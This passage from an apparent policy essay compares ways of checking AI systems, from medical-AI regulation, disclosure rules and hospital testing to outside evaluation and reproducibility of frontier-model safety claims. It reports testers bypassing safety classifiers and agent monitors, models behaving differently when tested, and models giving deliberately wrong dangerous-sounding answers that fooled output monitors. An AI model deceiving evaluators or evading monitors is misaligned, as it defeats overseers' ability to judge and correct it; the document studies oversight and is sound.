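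The European Union has stricter rules, but they do not yet apply to medical devices. Its AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as "high-risk". Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, list the main duties: developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, document their design choices and how they handled data and bias, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028.

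The Act does not require developers to publish their code, but Article 74 lets the authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have not been enough. A regulator could then find mistakes that a written report does not show, if it has staff who can read the code and a reason to suspect a problem.

The Act might also discourage openness. Wernick and Meding argue that its exemption for scientific research covers systems that researchers use among themselves, but not systems they put online, even for free. A university that published a working diagnostic system could then face the same duties as a company, with fines of up to €15 million. Other lawyers think the Act has little effect on research. But until the question is settled, a cautious university might keep its system private, which would leave outsiders with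 less to check.

### Facts for hospitals and readers

Since January 2025, American developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts, known as *source attributes*, about any predictive tool in the software. These include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

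A hospital can use such facts to spot a likely weakness, such as the shortage of Siemens images in the training data of Google's mammography system. But it has to take the developer's word for the results. For example, a summary of Epic's alarm would have given Epic's own accuracy figures.

The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules, published the change in October in a rule known as HTI-5. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that developers will no longer have to supply source attributes or manage the risks of predictive tools under the certification programme. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and, after many objections, removed only 14, but it still dropped its AI transparency requirements.

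According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC said at the proposal stage that nobody had shown these requirements to be clinically useful. In the final rule, it relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The reports are probably accurate, but they came from the companies that had to do the paperwork, and low use is a weak reason for dropping the requirement. A nurse responding to an alarm has no time to read about the training data, but the committee that chooses the software may need to read about it only once.

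Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) describes warnings during the consultation that providers would have to check products themselves and negotiate for features that used to be standard. ONC replied that customers probably already pay for those features and may now see what each one costs. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also argues that developers will have more time to meet customers' needs and face more competition. These changes may help with features that hospitals can see, but a hospital can't easily shop around for a more honest account of training data if nobody has to provide one. Large hospital groups will probably get the information by insisting on it, but a small rural hospital may not.

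FDA guidance could still lead developers to disclose some of the lost information. To qualify for the exemption from device rules, decision-support software has to let professionals review the basis of its advice. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, "whether or not it is proprietary". The account should be detailed enough for doctors to judge whether the data resemble their own patients and whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate. But these recommendations are not binding, and the FDA does not review exempt software or the account of it before hospitals start using it.

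Gary Collins and colleagues published a similar checklist for papers on medical prediction models, TRIPOD+AI, in the *BMJ*. Its 27 items cover topics such as how researchers chose patients, handled missing data and measured performance, including differences between groups. Under one item, researchers should give enough detail about the model for others to make predictions for new patients, and state any restrictions on access. A company can satisfy the second part by stating that its model is proprietary. TRIPOD+AI is therefore good for finding gaps in a study, such as a missing count of excluded patients, but it cannot show whether the program did what the paper describes.

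### Testing on a hospital's own patients

A hospital can find out whether a system works for its patients by running it for a few months without showing staff its predictions, and then comparing them with what happened. If staff saw the alarms, a doctor might respond to a correct warning and prevent the illness. The records would then show an alarm for a patient who stayed well, which looks like a false alarm.

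Small hospitals may have too few patients to measure a system's accuracy precisely. Suppose an alarm catches 40 of the 50 sepsis cases a hospital sees in a year, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the hospital can't tell whether the alarm misses one case in three or one in nine. With 500 cases and the same success rate, the interval would be about 76% to 83%. The problem is worse for particular groups, since only a few of the 50 patients may be pregnant, for example. Hospitals could pool their results, but only if they use the same version of the system and define sepsis the same way.

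A local test measures the whole system, including how it handles the hospital's own records, which a review of the code might miss. It does not show why the system fails, however. If an alarm performs badly on one ward, the hospital can raise the threshold or switch the alarm off there, but only someone with access to the model can find out whether the cause was the training data or, say, a laboratory that reports results in different units.

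### Public test platforms

Karpurapu and colleagues propose a way to test medical AI without making each hospital do the work alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested commercial systems that recognise faces and voices. In its face-recognition tests, developers send software that NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST runs it on images the developers have never seen and publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

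In 2019 NIST used this method to compare how 189 face-recognition algorithms performed on different groups of people. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake two people for the same person when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not have this problem with Asian faces, which suggests that the training data mattered. NIST could not confirm this because it did not have the data.

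For medicine, the team suggests starting with common deadly diseases for which early detection helps and hospitals already collect the necessary data. Its main examples are irregular heartbeats and breast cancer. NIST, the FDA or an independent consortium could run the tests and report results for each group of patients. Such a platform could settle the argument about Apple's heartbeat alerts by testing them on recordings, including noisy ones. The team also suggests letting people upload their own recordings to see which company's watch works best for them, provided the platform doesn't keep the data.

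Karpurapu and colleagues want both large public datasets and testing platforms, but the same data can't serve both purposes for long, because a good score means little once developers can train on the test recordings. NIST avoids this by keeping its images private. A medical platform would need some public data for research and a separate hidden collection for tests, which it would have to keep replacing because developers learn a little from every score. That would be expensive, and companies would also have to take part. A regulator or a large buyer could require participation for approval or purchase, which would work better than relying on volunteers.

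A platform may also miss problems outside the model, such as the fault in Philips's heart-monitoring service.

### Confidential access for independent investigators

Critics of Google's mammography paper asked that at least some independent investigators get access to the data. The same arrangement can cover the code and weights. The investigators sign a confidentiality agreement, examine the system on the company's computers or a secure platform, and publish their conclusions but not the data, code or weights.

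Only investigators with this kind of access, or a regulator that demands the source code, can find mistakes in it. The investigators can rerun the statistics and check whether the program kept training and test patients apart. If they also have the weights, they can try the system on new patients. Karpurapu and colleagues argue that code and artificial data cannot replace a test on real, independent data, which is right for measuring the system's accuracy. But the code and a record of how the program divided patients would be more useful than another dataset for finding a mistake in that division.

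Confidential access to health data is already routine in some places. Researchers who use UK Biobank work on its cloud platform and can't download individual records. Karpurapu and colleagues complain about long waits and the cost, which was £3,000 for three years plus charges for computing. One 48-hour run on a large machine would cost £94. These delays and costs are inconvenient for a small university group, but would hardly be a serious obstacle to an official investigation of a product used on millions of people.

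Legal limits, patients' consent and the terms set by ethics boards can be harder to deal with. Ethics boards' terms kept Google from sharing its American mammograms. Karpurapu's team suggests that ethics boards should require a data-sharing plan before approving a study, and that consent forms should allow later research by default. The team also asks whether it is ethical to recruit patients without telling them that nobody will be able to reproduce the study. The proposed changes could help with future systems but would do little for data that hospitals have already collected.

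Readers still have to trust the investigators. A company that chooses and pays them can pick friendly ones, limit their time or object to their report. They would be easier to trust if a regulator or journal chose them and they could publish without the company's approval. The public would also need to know what they asked to see but did not receive.

### Outside testing of general models

Developers of general models already use outside testers before release. Britain's AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and the non-profit METR sometimes get early access. They mostly send the model requests and study its answers, without receiving its weights.

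Some outside testers also examine the protections around a model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their *classifiers*, the programs that screen requests and answers. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their protections. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic would probably not have published the details of these systems, so confidential access produced information that publication would not have.

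However, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, concluded in 2026 that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Alexander Panfilov and colleagues also found that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is deliberately wrong (cited in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, 2026). These answers fooled every monitor that looked only at the model's output. Panfilov's team could detect them by reading the activity inside the network, which requires the weights or similar access. So a tester who can only send requests may overestimate or underestimate how dangerous a model is.

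Testers may also disagree about what they have shown. A hospital that tests a sepsis alarm can count the cases it missed, but nobody can list everything a general model might do. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that ordinary AI research has to show what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what nobody can make it do. A week of failed attacks is weak evidence of that unless readers know how hard the testers tried.

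### What the law makes developers of general models disclose

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. They must also assess the risks of models they use only inside the company and send the state summaries, normally every three months.

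In Europe, companies can meet many of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models by following a voluntary code of practice. They document how they built and tested a model, mostly for regulators and businesses that build on it. Developers of the most capable models also report on their safety tests and protections. Charnock and colleagues note that these reports must describe how a company uses the model in its own AI development.

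Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice requires a company to publish its source code or weights. But the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when evaluating it. So, as with medical devices, European officials may be able to see things that the public can't.

These reports can make a company commit to facts, which helps if something later goes wrong. They are less useful for checking whether a safety claim is true. Charnock and colleagues complain that neither set of rules specifies what a company should disclose about internal use. They suggest, for example, reporting how long models work without human supervision and what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews.

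### Should safety claims be reproducible?

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, to demand better evidence for published claims that a highly capable model is safe enough to release, falls below some danger threshold or has adequate protections. They argue that AI researchers have the usual standard backwards, because outsiders can rerun a minor image-recognition result but not a test that a company uses to justify releasing a powerful model.

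The information outsiders need to check a system depends on the claim. If a company says its model refuses 94% of harmful requests, outsiders need the requests, the scoring rules, the instructions for whoever judged the answers, and the exact version of the model. They can then repeat the test through hosted access if the company keeps that version available. If the company says its safety training cut toxic answers by 80%, outsiders also need the training settings, the model as it was before that training, and the separate model that scored answers during training. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that companies almost never release that scoring model.

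One proposal sets three levels of disclosure. Normally, authors would publish everything needed to rerun the test. If that would create a serious risk, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. If even that is too dangerous, as it might be for tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, they could describe their results but not use them to claim that a model is safe to release. This last rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it lets a company keep its secrets but limits what it can claim.

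Even a cooperative company can fall far short of this standard, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a long technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI and a British research centre evaluated the model independently. But Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that key parts of the risk assessment are redacted and that outsiders cannot reproduce the results most relevant to safety. They do credit Anthropic with running one test on a fixed set of about 100,000 web documents so that it could be repeated.

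Navaie proposes a broader code for safety research, with four levels of disclosure to allow for dangerous information and commercial secrets. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI safety, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations.

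NeurIPS may be the wrong place to enforce such a rule. Companies publish most of their safety claims on their own websites, and a conference can refuse only the papers it receives. Vishwarupe and colleagues credit the NeurIPS reproducibility checklist with raising standards, but Coakley's team, in a large survey of AI papers, found little sign that checklists had sped up the sharing of code and data. A regulator would probably have more effect by applying the same three levels to the reports companies already have to file.

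Companies have legitimate objections to disclosing more. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of how a company uses its own models could reveal its methods to competitors. If rivals learn that a company is devoting much more computing power to internal research, they might feel pressure to do the same. A description of the safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them. Charnock's team thinks developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing general summaries, delaying the release of some facts, and giving sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence.

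This works well for information about safeguards, where the public gains little from the details and attackers could gain a lot. It works less well for trade secrets, because the company decides what counts as one and has an incentive to include anything embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues admit that summaries can limit damage to a company's reputation but can't stop a regulator from being alarmed by what it learns, which seems like an advantage. An auditor who can compare the redacted report with the full one could also say whether the company had removed only what it needed to.

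### Which check answers which question?

The table compares these ways of checking a system. An asterisk marks the questions that require code, weights or data to answer fully. Confidential access is enough to find out why a system fails, but others can improve it only if they receive the material themselves.

| Way of checking | Does it work here? | For whom does it fail? | Why does it fail?* | Can others improve it?* |
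|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's review | Only as far as the company's tests resemble local use | Partly, if the tests included enough people from each group | Sometimes, if the regulator can demand the code | No |
| Factual summary | No, but it shows what to test | Partly, on the developer's word | It may suggest a cause | No |
| Test on a hospital's own patients | Yes, with enough cases | Yes for large groups, rarely for small ones | No | No |
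| Public test platform | Partly, if its data resemble local patients | Yes | No | No |
| Confidential access | Only if investigators add local data | Yes, with results for each patient | Yes, with the code and data | No, though the developer can use the findings |
| Outside testing of a general model | Partly, for the uses tested | Partly | Rarely, without the weights | No, though the developer can use the findings |
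| Published code, weights and data | Yes, after a local test | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the licence allows it |
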